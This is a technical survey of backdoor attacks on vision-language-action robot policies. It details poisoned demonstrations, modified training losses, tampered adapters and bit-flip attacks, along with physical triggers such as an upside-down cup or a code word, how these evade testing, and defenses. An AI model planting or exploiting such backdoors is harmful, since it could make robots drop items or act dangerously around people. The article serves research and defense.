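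Conflicting updates probably weaken backdoors, but they can't fully explain such a collapse. Huang and colleagues also found mostly conflicting updates in OpenVLA-OFT, yet that model still learned to react to the trigger from five GoBA demonstrations and kept most of its clean performance. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues poisoned LIBERO-Long data with a visible trigger but left out the invisible pattern that their method adds to reduce the conflict, the policy reached the attacker's goal in only 3.2% of rollouts, but clean success was still 88.1%.

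Coherent movements don't guarantee a working backdoor either. Li and colleagues replaced the actions in 4% of the demonstrations with a complete action sequence chosen by the attacker. With only an object as the trigger, OpenVLA carried out that sequence in 98.9% of rollouts on LIBERO-Object but in only 5.3% on LIBERO-Goal.

### Upside-down cups and background objects

An out-of-place red mug might make someone suspicious. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used less conspicuous triggers for π0. Some were object states, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. Others were part of the background, such as a potted plant or a person wearing a watch.

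Their attacker fine-tunes a public model and releases it as an improved version. The fine-tuning does use poisoned demonstrations, five per task, and a modified loss. But the attacker keeps the demonstrations, and a user who downloads the model receives only the weights.

In flow matching, the early steps from noise to movement set the general direction, and the later ones refine it. The modified loss exploits this by training a backdoor that changes only the early steps when the trigger is present, so the arm moves smoothly but ends in the wrong place. Another term in the loss keeps the strength of the model's output close to normal. Without that term, the arm moved in jerks and its speed peaked at roughly three times the usual maximum.

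An and colleagues tested one version that sends the arm to a fixed pose and another that shifts its movement slightly, so that the gripper misses its object. The table shows the share of triggered rollouts in which the robot failed its task under the second version and under BadVLA, which they adapted to π0.

| Suite | Object state, BadVLA | Object state, FlowHijack | Background, BadVLA | Background, FlowHijack |
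|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 13.4% | 91.1% | 15.3% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Object | 68.9% | 73.1% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 11.2% | 100% | 11.7% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Long | 62.2% | 64.4% | 67.1% | 88.9% |

When the trigger was absent, models backdoored by FlowHijack with these triggers had a success rate at most 3.4 percentage points below the untampered model's. The failure rates include failures that the trigger did not cause. This matters most on LIBERO-Long, where untampered π0 fails 14.8% of its rollouts without a trigger.

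An and colleagues suggest that BadVLA struggles because a good vision model gives an upright cup and an upside-down one nearly the same features, so forcing those features apart would work against what the model has learned. This explanation fits the results on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Object, however, the two methods are within five points of each other, and BadVLA does slightly better with the background trigger, so its weakness with subtle triggers seems to depend on the tasks.

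The policy was sensitive to the cup's orientation but not to its size or position. On LIBERO-Goal, an upside-down cup caused failure in at least 95% of rollouts in all three positions tested and at sizes from half to twice the original. The failure rate was around 10% when the cup stood upright or lay on its side. A tester who suspected the cup would therefore have to turn it over to find the hidden behavior. By contrast, most of the GoBA policies responded only to a cookie of the size used in training.

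### Altering the stored weights

An attacker may also start from a finished model. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who shares tampered adapter weights on a public platform. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customizes a large model, and developers often exchange adapters instead of whole models.

Chen and colleagues confined the backdoor to parts of the network that normal tasks hardly use, about 1.8% of the adjustable weights. The policy reached the attacker's goal in 72.5% of triggered rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial and 74.8% on LIBERO-Object. Unlike BadVLA, this attack produced a behavior the attacker chose. But without the trigger, the policy succeeded only 78.1% of the time on LIBERO-Spatial, compared with 91.5% for an untampered model. A buyer who knew the expected rate could notice the difference.

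*FlipVLA*, from November 2026, shows that a backdoor can be planted without any training. The attacker changes fewer than a hundred of the bits that store the weights of a model with billions of parameters. This is possible because a pretrained model already represents which objects are in view. The altered bits make the representation of one object interfere with the robot's actions.

The researchers tested the attack in simulation on OpenVLA-OFT and on GR00T N1.7, a flow-matching model from NVIDIA. Across the four LIBERO suites, the attack success rate was between 90.22% and 100%, measured with the *BadVLA* formula, and clean success fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. As with BadVLA, the attack made the robot fail its task but did not make it pursue a goal chosen by the attacker. Changing the same number of bits at random left OpenVLA-OFT unable to complete any tasks, so the attacker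 must know the model well enough to choose which bits to change.

The trigger was a red mug, and the backdoor was fairly selective. In tests, the altered OpenVLA-OFT completed at most 1.85% of its tasks with a red mug in view, but more than 92% with a green, blue, yellow or cyan one. Orange mugs lowered the rate to between 65% and 83%, so an object similar to the trigger could activate the backdoor by accident or reveal it during testing.

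Hardware faults can flip bits in a computer's memory, which motivated the study. The experiments measure only what happens after the bits change. They don't show that an attacker could change exactly those bits on a working robot.

### What the data and the weights can reveal

A defender who can inspect only the training data might find demonstrations like those in GoBA, but a clean dataset doesn't show that the finished policy is safe. In BadVLA, the customer's demonstrations are all genuine, and the provider adds the trigger to images during training. In FlowHijack, the attacker never shares the poisoned recordings, and FlipVLA doesn't use poisoned recordings at all.

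These backdoors all end up in the model's weights, so a defender who has only the weights can still look for them there. If the model was sound when its developer released it, the defender can compare a checksum of their copy with the developer's, which will reveal even a single altered bit. They would have to repeat the check on the copy in the robot's memory, because bits can change after the model has loaded.

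A checksum can't detect a backdoor planted by the developer or training provider, because the official file is itself compromised. Comparing that file with the public base model doesn't show whether it has a backdoor, because honest fine-tuning also changes the weights. BadVLA leaves a large gap between the features of clean and triggered images, but measuring that gap requires images that contain the trigger, and the defender doesn't know what the trigger is.

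Customers with trusted demonstrations could train the policy themselves, but they usually hire a provider to avoid that expense. Fine-tuning the delivered model on the same demonstrations is cheaper, but some backdoors, such as INFUSE in *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), are designed to survive fine-tuning.

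## Do physical triggers work on real robots?

Physical triggers work on real robot arms, though often less reliably than in simulation. Researchers have demonstrated them on at least six arm models, from a cheap 3D-printed one to industrial ones. Many of these tests used only 5 to 30 rollouts per condition, and none of the studies described here reports an attack on a robot in everyday use.

### What changes outside the simulator

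*CIS-BA* (2025), a paper on backdoors in object detectors, lists lighting, viewing angle and distance as key factors in how reliably physical triggers work. Robots add another complication because their policies may combine images from several cameras, only some of which show the trigger.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured several of these effects in *Beyond the Patch*. They took a policy with no backdoor and computed surface patterns that make an object draw the policy's gripper toward it. The policy's task was to move the gripper to a soup can, using a wrist camera whose view changes with every movement. Their results show how well a visual pattern keeps working in real conditions, but a trained trigger might do better or worse.

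In simulation, a flat patch drew the gripper to itself in 73.0% of episodes when the camera viewed it almost straight on, and a patterned 3D object did so in 78.0%. At viewing angles of 70 to 90 degrees, the patch's rate fell to 10.6%, because a flat surface almost disappears when seen from the side, and the object's rate fell to 34.2%. Switching from one camera to two lowered the object's rate from 79.1% to 63.3%.

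Lee and colleagues then put the patterns on real cubes and cylinders and tested them on a Fetch robot, with 30 trials for each object in each of two settings. The gripper went to the patterned object in 50% to 73% of trials, compared with 72% to 76% in the matching simulations. When other items hid 40% to 70% of the object, the rate was 43% in one setting and 37% in the other. Under steady dim or bright light, the rate was between 47% and 57%, but light that kept changing during the trial lowered it to 37% and 33% in the two settings.

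These results suggest that a sticker, being a flat patch, would work best under a fixed overhead camera and poorly for a wrist camera that approaches from the side. There is little direct evidence on this, since none of the real-robot backdoor experiments described here used a sticker as the trigger. The red dot that opens the gripper in DropVLA, which *TMT* illustrates on a LIBERO task, exists only in simulation.

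### Everyday objects on two industrial arms

In the September 2026 workshop paper *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained poisoned policies for two commercial industrial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, and tested them on the hardware. In the color-sorting task, the robot puts a gray screw in the left container and a black one in the right. In the machinery-boxing task, it moves items from a table to a tray and places them according to color. The planted behavior was to drop one item, either the black screw or some blue solder wire, while lifting it.

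Zhang and colleagues altered five episodes, for a poisoning ratio of 0.1, changing only one segment of the movement in each. The triggers were common workshop objects near the edge of the overhead camera's view, away from the items the robot had to handle.

| Task | Arm | Task completed without trigger | Planted failure with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color sorting | FANUC | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
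| Color sorting | xArm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Machinery boxing | FANUC | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Machinery boxing | xArm | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The planted failure appeared in 36 of the 40 triggered rollouts (90%; 95% confidence interval 76% to 97%). Without the trigger, the policies completed 37 of 40 rollouts. Zhang and colleagues give no results for an unpoisoned policy, so it's unclear whether the poisoning caused any of the three failures. They also don't report what happens when the trigger object moves or the light changes.

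As with DropVLA, the policy only had to open the gripper at the wrong moment. Huang and colleagues poisoned a policy on a different real arm, where it had to carry a cup to a plate. It did so in 8 of 20 triggered trials on one task and 14 of 20 on another. Fu and colleagues tested a backdoor on a two-camera arm that only had to disrupt the task. With a purple block as the trigger, the policy succeeded in only 1 of 30 rollouts on each of two tasks.

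### Why motion limits let the wrong action through

An industrial arm has its own safeguards. Its controller limits joint positions, speeds, accelerations, torques and contact forces. If a command would exceed these limits, the controller clips it, rejects it or stops the arm. In simplified form, it accepts action $a$ in state $x$ if

$$f(x,a)\in S,\qquad S=\{x:\; q_{\min}\le q\le q_{\max},\;\; |\dot q|\le \dot q_{\max},\;\; |F|\le F_{\max}\}$$

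where $f(x,a)$ is the resulting state, $q$ the joint positions, $\dot q$ their speeds and $F$ the forces. This condition doesn't depend on the task. Opening the gripper above the table keeps all of these quantities within their limits. The controller can't simply forbid the gripper to open in mid-task either, because every correct placement ends that way. To reject the planted action, a safeguard would need to know that the black screw hasn't reached its container yet. The same applies to two other examples from Zhang and colleagues, a battery inserted the wrong way round and an object placed in the wrong container.

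Motion limits restrict what an attacker can make the arm do. A speed limit might have stopped the jerky variant of FlowHijack, but probably not the finished attack, which moved the arm smoothly.

### Retraining and masking, with five rollouts each

Zhang and colleagues also compared two defenses on the color-sorting task. One was clean fine-tuning, at three levels labeled 2%, 4% and 8%. The other leaves the policy unchanged and masks parts of the camera image while the robot is running. It uses clean demonstrations to identify the regions that matter to the task, checks whether the policy's attention falls outside them, and removes suspicious regions before the policy receives the image.

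The table shows the results with the trigger present. The 95% confidence intervals in parentheses follow from the counts by the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method.

| Defense | Planted failure | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 2% | 4 of 5 (28–99%) | 0 of 5 (0–52%) |
| Fine-tuning, 4% | 4 of 5 (28–99%) | 0 of 5 (0–52%) |
| Fine-tuning, 8% | 3 of 5 (15–95%) | 0 of 5 (0–52%) |
| Masking | 1 of 5 (1–72%) | 5 of 5 (48–100%) |

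These intervals are very wide. For five successes in five rollouts, the lower limit is the success rate $p$ at which five straight successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving $p^5=0.025$ gives $p\approx 0.48$, so a defense that works only about half the time could succeed in all five rollouts.

Even so, the difference in completed tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. If masking and one level of fine-tuning were equally good, and five of their ten rollouts succeeded, all five successes would belong to the same defense only 0.8% of the time (2 of 252 possible arrangements). The evidence that masking reduces the planted failure itself is much weaker, because a split at least as uneven as 4 of 5 against 1 of 5 would occur by chance 21% of the time.

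In 4 of the 15 rollouts after fine-tuning, the robot neither showed the planted failure nor completed the task. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the fine-tuned policies performed without the trigger, so the fine-tuning may have damaged them. They also don't explain why one of the five masking rollouts counts as a successful attack, although the robot completed its task in all five. Perhaps the arm dropped the screw and picked it up again.

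Masking had little effect on the robot's speed. In ten minutes, the robot completed 29 task cycles with masking and 32 without when it ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots. When it ran on a desktop graphics card, it completed 32 with masking and 31 without.

The method protects only against triggers outside the work area, and an attacker could mark the screw or the arm instead. Zhang and colleagues point out that the robot's own movements would often hide such a trigger, which could make the attack less reliable. But in the Fetch experiments, a patterned object still attracted the gripper in more than a third of trials when much of the object was hidden, which suggests that hiding the trigger offers limited protection.

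### A patch, a cube and a code word

Li and colleagues tested three attacks on a real Franka arm controlled by π0-fast, over 200 trials. One was an adversarial patch, which they printed and placed in the scene. The other two were backdoors, DropVLA and their own BackdoorVLA, each planted by poisoning 4% of the data. They scored each attack differently, so the success rates can't be compared across attacks. The simulation figures are averages for the same model on LIBERO.

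| Attack | Trigger on the real arm | What counts as success | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | Printed patch | The robot fails its task | 24.8% | 42.5% |
| DropVLA | Blue cube | The arm stays motionless throughout | 94.0% | 20.0% |
| BackdoorVLA | Blue cube and the word "magic" | The robot carries out the attacker's sequence | 48.2% | 50.0% |

Li and colleagues write that the attacks did worse on the real arm than in simulation, but for π0-fast this is true only of DropVLA. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the simulated trigger was a red dot in the image and the real one was a cube. The scoring also suits DropVLA poorly. The attack makes the gripper open, and in the example that Li and colleagues show, the arm drops a piece of fried chicken halfway through the task, so a rollout like that would not count as motionless.

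The printed patch may have had almost no effect. The only clean success rate given for the real arm is 60.0%, for the BackdoorVLA policies. If the untampered policy also succeeded in 60% of its rollouts without the patch, it would have failed 40% of them, compared with 42.5% when the patch was present.

BackdoorVLA provides better evidence of control, because success required a particular sequence of actions, such as putting the fried chicken on a plate. But the test on the real arm always combined the cube with a code word in the instruction. In simulation, π0-fast carried out the attacker's sequence in 55.0% of rollouts with the word alone and 41.5% with the object alone. The word may therefore have caused most of the effect on the real arm, and the 50.0% figure doesn't measure the effect of the cube alone.

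### Why does reliability drop on a real arm?

A low attack success rate may mean that the robot failed to recognize the trigger or that it performs tasks poorly in general. An early study, *TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the difference. It attacked a UR3e arm controlled by a language model that plans the task, a vision model that locates the objects, and fixed routines that move the arm. The attacker inserts an extra model that, when a trigger is in view, changes the object names before they reach the vision model. For example, with a yellow CD on the table, a robot told to put rubbish in a bin may try to put the bin in the rubbish.

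Wang and colleagues tested four versions of the attack on a real robot arm, using 18 instructions. Average success ranged from 17% to 56%, while the three versions they also tested in simulators reached 86% to 90% there. Much of this gap came from weak vision models. With two of the four vision models, the robot completed only 31% to 35% of its normal tasks. With a stronger one, Qwen-vl-max, it completed 89%, and the version of the attack that substitutes a target chosen by the attacker succeeded 83% of the time.

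Trigger recognition was also unreliable. The simplest version used a small model trained on phone photos. It gave the attacker's answer for 38% of test images containing the trigger when they came from the same phone, but for only 22% and 32% when they came from two robot-mounted cameras. A version based on GPT-4o sometimes mistook a blue bin or a blue umbrella for its trigger, a blue block, so other blue objects could set off the attack by accident.

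In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared object triggers with the arm's starting pose, a trigger that doesn't depend on the camera. They trained five kinds of policy on five real tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg, and ran them on a low-cost SO-101 arm. The table shows their results averaged over all policies and tasks. An attack counts as successful if the robot fails its task.

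| Attack | Trigger | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Object | 81.7% | 67.5% |
| TrojanRobot | Object | 79.3% | 56.4% |
| State Backdoor | Starting pose | 82.2% | 93.6% |

The three attacks perform almost equally well in simulation, but on the real arm the object triggers do much worse than the starting-pose attack. Guo and colleagues attribute this to changes in the camera images between training and use. This is plausible, since lighting doesn't affect the joint sensors' readings of the arm's pose, but they didn't test it by varying lighting and viewpoint separately. They also had an interest in showing that object triggers are unreliable, because the starting-pose attack is their own. Some of their figures are hard to interpret, too. They describe 100 trials per task, but 100 trials that each succeed or fail can't produce a rate such as 54.7%.

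### Training a trigger to work from any viewpoint

An attacker who controls training can prepare a policy for changes in the trigger's appearance. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of this idea. It used an image-editing model to add objects such as balloons and footballs to street photos, then trained a vision-language model on each edited photo with dangerous driving advice and on its original with normal advice.

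The model recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of 100 real photos of people holding a red balloon. The study scored only the model's written answers and did not involve a moving car. The attack was more likely to fail in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles. Without the original photos, the model also gave the dangerous advice for at least 96% of ordinary images, which anyone testing it would have noticed.

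*BEAT*, presented at ICLR 2026, applies a similar method to household agents. The agent moves through simulated rooms, so it may see a trigger object from across the room or from right above it. A vision-language model chooses high-level actions, such as picking up a named object, but doesn't control the motors. In one set of tests, the trigger was a knife, which the agent was meant to put on the sofa. In another, it was a vase, which the agent was meant to drop on the floor.

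The training data show the trigger in many scenes and positions, but ordinary training on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples still gave poor results. One model started the hidden behavior in 81.3% of scenarios without the trigger. The researchers therefore added a second stage that uses pairs of images with the same instruction and action history. The images differ only in whether the trigger is present, and the model is trained to prefer the attacker's action when it is and the normal action when it isn't.

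| Benchmark | Model | Attacker's goal reached, first stage only | Attacker's goal reached, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGibson (knife) | Qwen2-VL | 47.6% | 77.9% |
| OmniGibson (knife) | InternVL3 | 46.5% | 74.1% |
| ALFRED (vase) | Qwen2-VL | 40.2% | 59.2% |
| ALFRED (vase) | InternVL3 | 69.0% | 80.8% |

After the second stage, the false activations disappeared in all four cases. The backdoor also worked in places outside the training data. When the knife was in bathrooms, gardens, garages and other unlikely locations, the agent started the hidden behavior 92.3% of the time. The GoBA policies triggered by a cookie were much more selective. A tester therefore can't assume that moving a suspicious object, or viewing it from farther away, will switch a backdoor off.

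BEAT has not been tried on a real robot, and a policy controlling a robot arm would have to recognize the trigger object and then produce precise movements. The attack also depended on a reasonably clear view of the object. In most of the failed vase tests, the backdoor never activated, in part because the vase was too small in the image or partly hidden.

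## Can the same dependence arise without an attacker?

A policy can learn to depend on an irrelevant object just because of how people recorded its demonstrations. There are many opportunities for this in ordinary robot data.

### Causal confusion and the brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example, which involves two hypothetical driving policies trained on the same recordings. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the light predicts the next action very well. The first policy learns to brake only when the light is on, so it may never start braking for a pedestrian. The second has to rely on the view of the road,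 and it drives better despite having less information.

De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, where the policy mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for the cause of that action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) traces the correlation to the hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the brake light.

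To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added a record of the previous action to several control tasks, for example as a small number in the corner of an Atari game. In Pong, this reduced the policy's error on held-out demonstrations but lowered its score when it played. They found the same pattern in another group's results from a driving simulation. A policy that also received the car's past path predicted held-out actions better, but it drove only about half as far (145 versus 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions.

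Held-out demonstrations don't reveal the problem because the misleading cue predicts the expert's actions there too. Once the policy is driving, its own actions determine whether the light is on. The proposed remedy is to train one policy with random subsets of its input features switched off, then use trial runs or an expert's answers to find the subset that works best. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that these results come from simplified environments in which the researchers had added the misleading feature themselves.

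Unlike a brake light, which the robot's own actions turn on, a cup on a table becomes a misleading cue because of how people assemble the dataset.

### A cup that appears with only one task

Suppose a dataset has 50 recordings in which the robot puts soup in a basket and 50 in which it puts a bowl on a plate. Both the soup and the bowl are on the table in every recording. By chance, a blue cup stood at the edge of the table throughout the soup recordings and was gone by the time the operator recorded the bowl task.

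Let $s_\ell$ be $+1$ if the instruction asks for the soup task and $-1$ if it asks for the bowl task, and let $s_c$ be $+1$ if the cup is in view and $-1$ if it isn't. A minimal policy chooses the soup task with probability

$$P(\text{soup})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_\ell s_\ell+w_c s_c)}}$$

where $w_\ell$ and $w_c$ are the weights it gives to the instruction and the cup. In all 100 recordings, $s_\ell$ equals $s_c$, so the average loss is

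$$\mathcal{L}=\ln\big(1+e^{-(w_\ell+w_c)}\big)$$

The loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. Very different policies therefore look equally good in training:

| Weight on instruction | Weight on cup | Training loss | Chance of choosing soup when told to move the bowl with the cup in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 98% |

Another thousand recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the cup would still match the instruction every time. The outcome depends on which cue the network learns more easily. According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), a policy can adopt an easy cue even when the true cause predicts the action better. Suppose the network represents the cup twice as strongly as the instruction, so $s_c$ is $\pm2$. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent increases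 the cup's weight twice as fast, giving it four times as much influence on the choice. At the same training loss, the policy would then choose the wrong task 92% of the time.

A single counterexample gives a policy that relies only on the cup a higher loss than one that relies only on the instruction. If the operator adds one recording of the bowl task with the cup in view, the cup policy has a loss of about 4 on that recording, which raises its average loss from 0.018 to 0.058. The instruction policy's average loss stays at 0.018. A large network might memorize the one exception instead of learning to rely on the instruction, so more counterexamples may be necessary in practice.

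### Why pooled robot datasets create shortcuts

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that such coincidences are built into the largest robot datasets. The laboratories that contributed to Open X-Embodiment each had their own rooms, cameras and tasks. In simulation, three policies trained on this collection kept picking up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. The two tasks come from different sub-datasets.

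The researchers examined 27 sub-datasets from the collection. They converted the first image of each recording into a feature vector and measured how similar pairs of vectors were:

$$S_{\text{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim D_i}\big[e^{-t\|x-x'\|^2}\big]},\qquad S_{\text{disparity}}=\frac{m(m-1)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i,\,x'\sim D_j}\big[e^{-t\|x-x'\|^2}\big]}$$

Diversity is high when images within one sub-dataset $D_i$ differ from each other. Disparity is high when images from different sub-datasets differ. Here $m$ is the number of sub-datasets, and the constant $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar.

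All the sub-datasets were far less diverse than common image collections. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than those collections. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters with little overlap, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset.

To connect these properties to shortcuts, they consider a relevant factor $u$, such as the instruction, and an irrelevant factor $v$, such as the camera viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset, the two are independent. The normalized mutual information $\bar I(u,v)$ is 0 if one factor reveals nothing about the other and 1 if each fully determines the other. For two equally weighted sub-datasets that share no values of either factor,

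$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4}$$

where $C_{\text{diversity}}$ adds up the entropies, in bits, of both factors in both sub-datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, the sum is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, the sum is 8 and $\bar I$ falls to 1/3. But the unnormalized mutual information is exactly 1 bit in both cases, because the viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from. Variety within sub-datasets dilutes the false correlation without breaking it.

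Overlap between sub-datasets can break this dependence. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on $\bar I$ that falls to 0 when both sub-datasets contain all the same tasks and viewpoints. But the limit ignores how often each task and viewpoint occurs, so it fails when the frequencies differ between them. Suppose 99% of recordings in one sub-dataset show task 1 and 99% use viewpoint 1, while the other sub-dataset has the same shares for task 2 and viewpoint 2. The formula gives a limit of 0, but the actual value is 0.86. A few shared recordings may therefore protect a policy less than the formula suggests.

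### Breaking the link between camera and task

Xing and colleagues tested the theory on a simplified LIBERO-Spatial with one bowl instead of two. They trained each policy on two groups of tasks, each with its own range of camera angles, then tested it with the angles swapped. People watched videos of the rollouts and scored each one 1 if the robot did the task paired with that camera angle in training, 0.5 if its behavior was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the instructed task, even unsuccessfully. The average score is called the shortcut degree.

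When each group had a narrow range of angles far from the other's, the policies relied completely on the camera angle and never completed the instructed task. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this dependence in all three policies tested: π0, a smaller VLA called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which takes no instruction. The policies stopped following the false cue before they became good at the right task, so measuring only success rates would have missed part of the improvement.

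More variety could also make the dependence worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoints, MiniVLA's success rate with swapped viewpoints dropped to zero. A similar correlation arose by accident in a Berkeley sub-dataset of Open X-Embodiment, where people's activity changed the background at the same times as the task changed.

In an experiment on a real arm, π0 was fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. The cameras were then swapped, and 10 trials were run per condition.

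| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object helped even though the new recordings never showed either bag's task from the opposite camera. They showed the policy that one instruction could go with both views. The extra training data may also explain some of the higher success rate.

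In another experiment, a banana always appeared with one camera and a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon with the other camera and no cloth. Training on the unmodified data gave a shortcut degree of 0.8 on the real arm. Digitally swapping the fruits between the training images reduced it to about a quarter.

Removing some demonstrations from the training data can also help. *CUPID* (2025) describes a real robot that pulls a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the training data, each movement appeared more often with one background color. A method that estimates which demonstrations cause failures flagged the horizontal pulls in front of a white background, and a policy trained without such demonstrations succeeded 84% of the time.

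Another option is to change the training objective. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the camera-swap test on LIBERO. An ordinary VLA had a shortcut degree of 0.73 and no successes. The paper's method, DILL, trains the policy to predict features of the coming images that stay the same when the viewpoint or background changes. It reduced the shortcut degree to 0.05 and raised success to 58%. DILL also used augmented data that the ordinary VLA lacked, but a separate test suggests that the data alone doesn't explain the gain. In LIBERO scenes with visual changes, DILL succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for a baseline with the same augmented data.

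### Distractors, backgrounds and moved objects

Camera angles are easy to control in an experiment, but robots in homes and factories will also encounter unfamiliar objects. Several groups have measured how well policies perform when this happens.

*What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested ACT, a small policy that outputs action chunks, by adding objects and containers that resembled the correct ones in color or shape. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) scattered up to 12 household objects around the target in simulation. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trained ACT with six irrelevant cubes in every recording and then took the cubes away. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered LIBERO scenes in seven ways, including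 changes to the background and the layout of objects.

| Change to the scene | Policy | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes added, fixed container (simulation) | ACT | 98.5% | 39.5% |
| Look-alikes added, movable container (simulation) | ACT | 99.7% | 14.0% |
| Look-alikes added, fixed container (real arm) | ACT | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Look-alikes added, movable container (real arm) | ACT | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
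| Six familiar cubes removed | ACT | 89% | 23% |
| Household clutter added | π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Household clutter added | CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% |
| Background changed | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 25.3% |
| Background changed | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 92.4% |
| Objects added or target moved | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% |
| Objects added or target moved | π0 | 94.2% | 70.4% |

The look-alikes mostly affected which object ACT chose rather than how well it moved. With three extra objects of the target's color, it picked the right one in only 39.2% of rollouts. After a correct pick, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time, and after lifting it, placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. Containers were easier to confuse when they had the same shape. Pasting artificial distractors into the training images raised success in the two simulated tasks to 100% and 64%.

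The clutter results are harder to interpret, because added objects can also block the arm or hide the target. π0 touched a distractor in 84% of the cluttered scenes. But it also confused objects, and in one scene it grasped a screwdriver instead of a spoon. On a real arm, π0 sometimes went for the wrong object with just one distractor. Fine-tuning on scenes with distractors raised its success rate from 47% to 65%, but adding those scenes also more than doubled the amount of fine-tuning data.

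The missing cubes are a doubtful example of a false correlation, although the study presents them as one. The cubes had the same colors and positions in every recording, so the policy couldn't have used them to predict the next action. A simpler explanation is that ACT's training data never included a table without them. When the researchers trained it with one to six cubes, each number equally often, and varied their colors and positions, success on the empty table rose to 91%. With six varied cubes every time, it was only 34%.

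In the LIBERO-Plus tests, adding unseen objects barely affected π0 and four other models, but moving the target sharply reduced their success. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a reason for this in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

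In these cases, the whole familiar scene acts as the cue, as the cup does in the worked example. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one, since the scene already revealed the task. When Fei and colleagues asked for another object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

Newer policies are much more robust to many of these changes. Fei and colleagues found that π0 succeeded 53.6% of the time overall on their benchmark. By October 2026, its successor π0.5 had reached 85.7% and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) had reached 87.8%, although new viewpoints and large rearrangements remained difficult. *RageVLA* (November 2026) reports that earlier VLAs still score close to zero on LIBERO-PRO once objects move or the task changes. To address this, it randomizes the position of every object and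 fixture during training.

### How accidental cues compare with backdoors

Accidental cues usually have to be common in the training data before a policy depends on them. In the camera experiments, each viewpoint always appeared with its own tasks, whereas a single poisoned demonstration was enough for DropVLA. The training loss explains much of this difference. Learning a backdoor's trigger lowers the loss, but an accidental cue often repeats information already in the instruction, so the policy can ignore it without increasing the loss. A rare coincidence could still act like a backdoor if it were the only visible sign of an unusual movement, but none of these experiments tested that.

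Backdoors also tend to respond to a narrower range of things. Most of the GoBA policies reacted only to a cookie of the size used in training, while objects that merely shared the target's color could mislead ACT. The tests partly explain this contrast, because backdoor researchers vary one trigger and robustness researchers change whole scenes. The resulting behavior differs more clearly, since an accidental cue typically causes a movement from the ordinary data at the wrong time, while an attacker can add a movement that no honest demonstrator would record. A familiar movement can also be dangerous, such as turning on a stove when nobody asked.

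Ordinary testing misses accidental cues because they are present in the test scenes and lead to the right action. LIBERO's standard test, for example, repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes in object positions, so a policy that has memorized the layout can score above 90%. Ordinary testing also misses backdoors, because their triggers are absent from the test scenes. A tester can expose accidental cues by recombining familiar objects, viewpoints and instructions, but finding a backdoor may require an object that appears nowhere in the tester's data.

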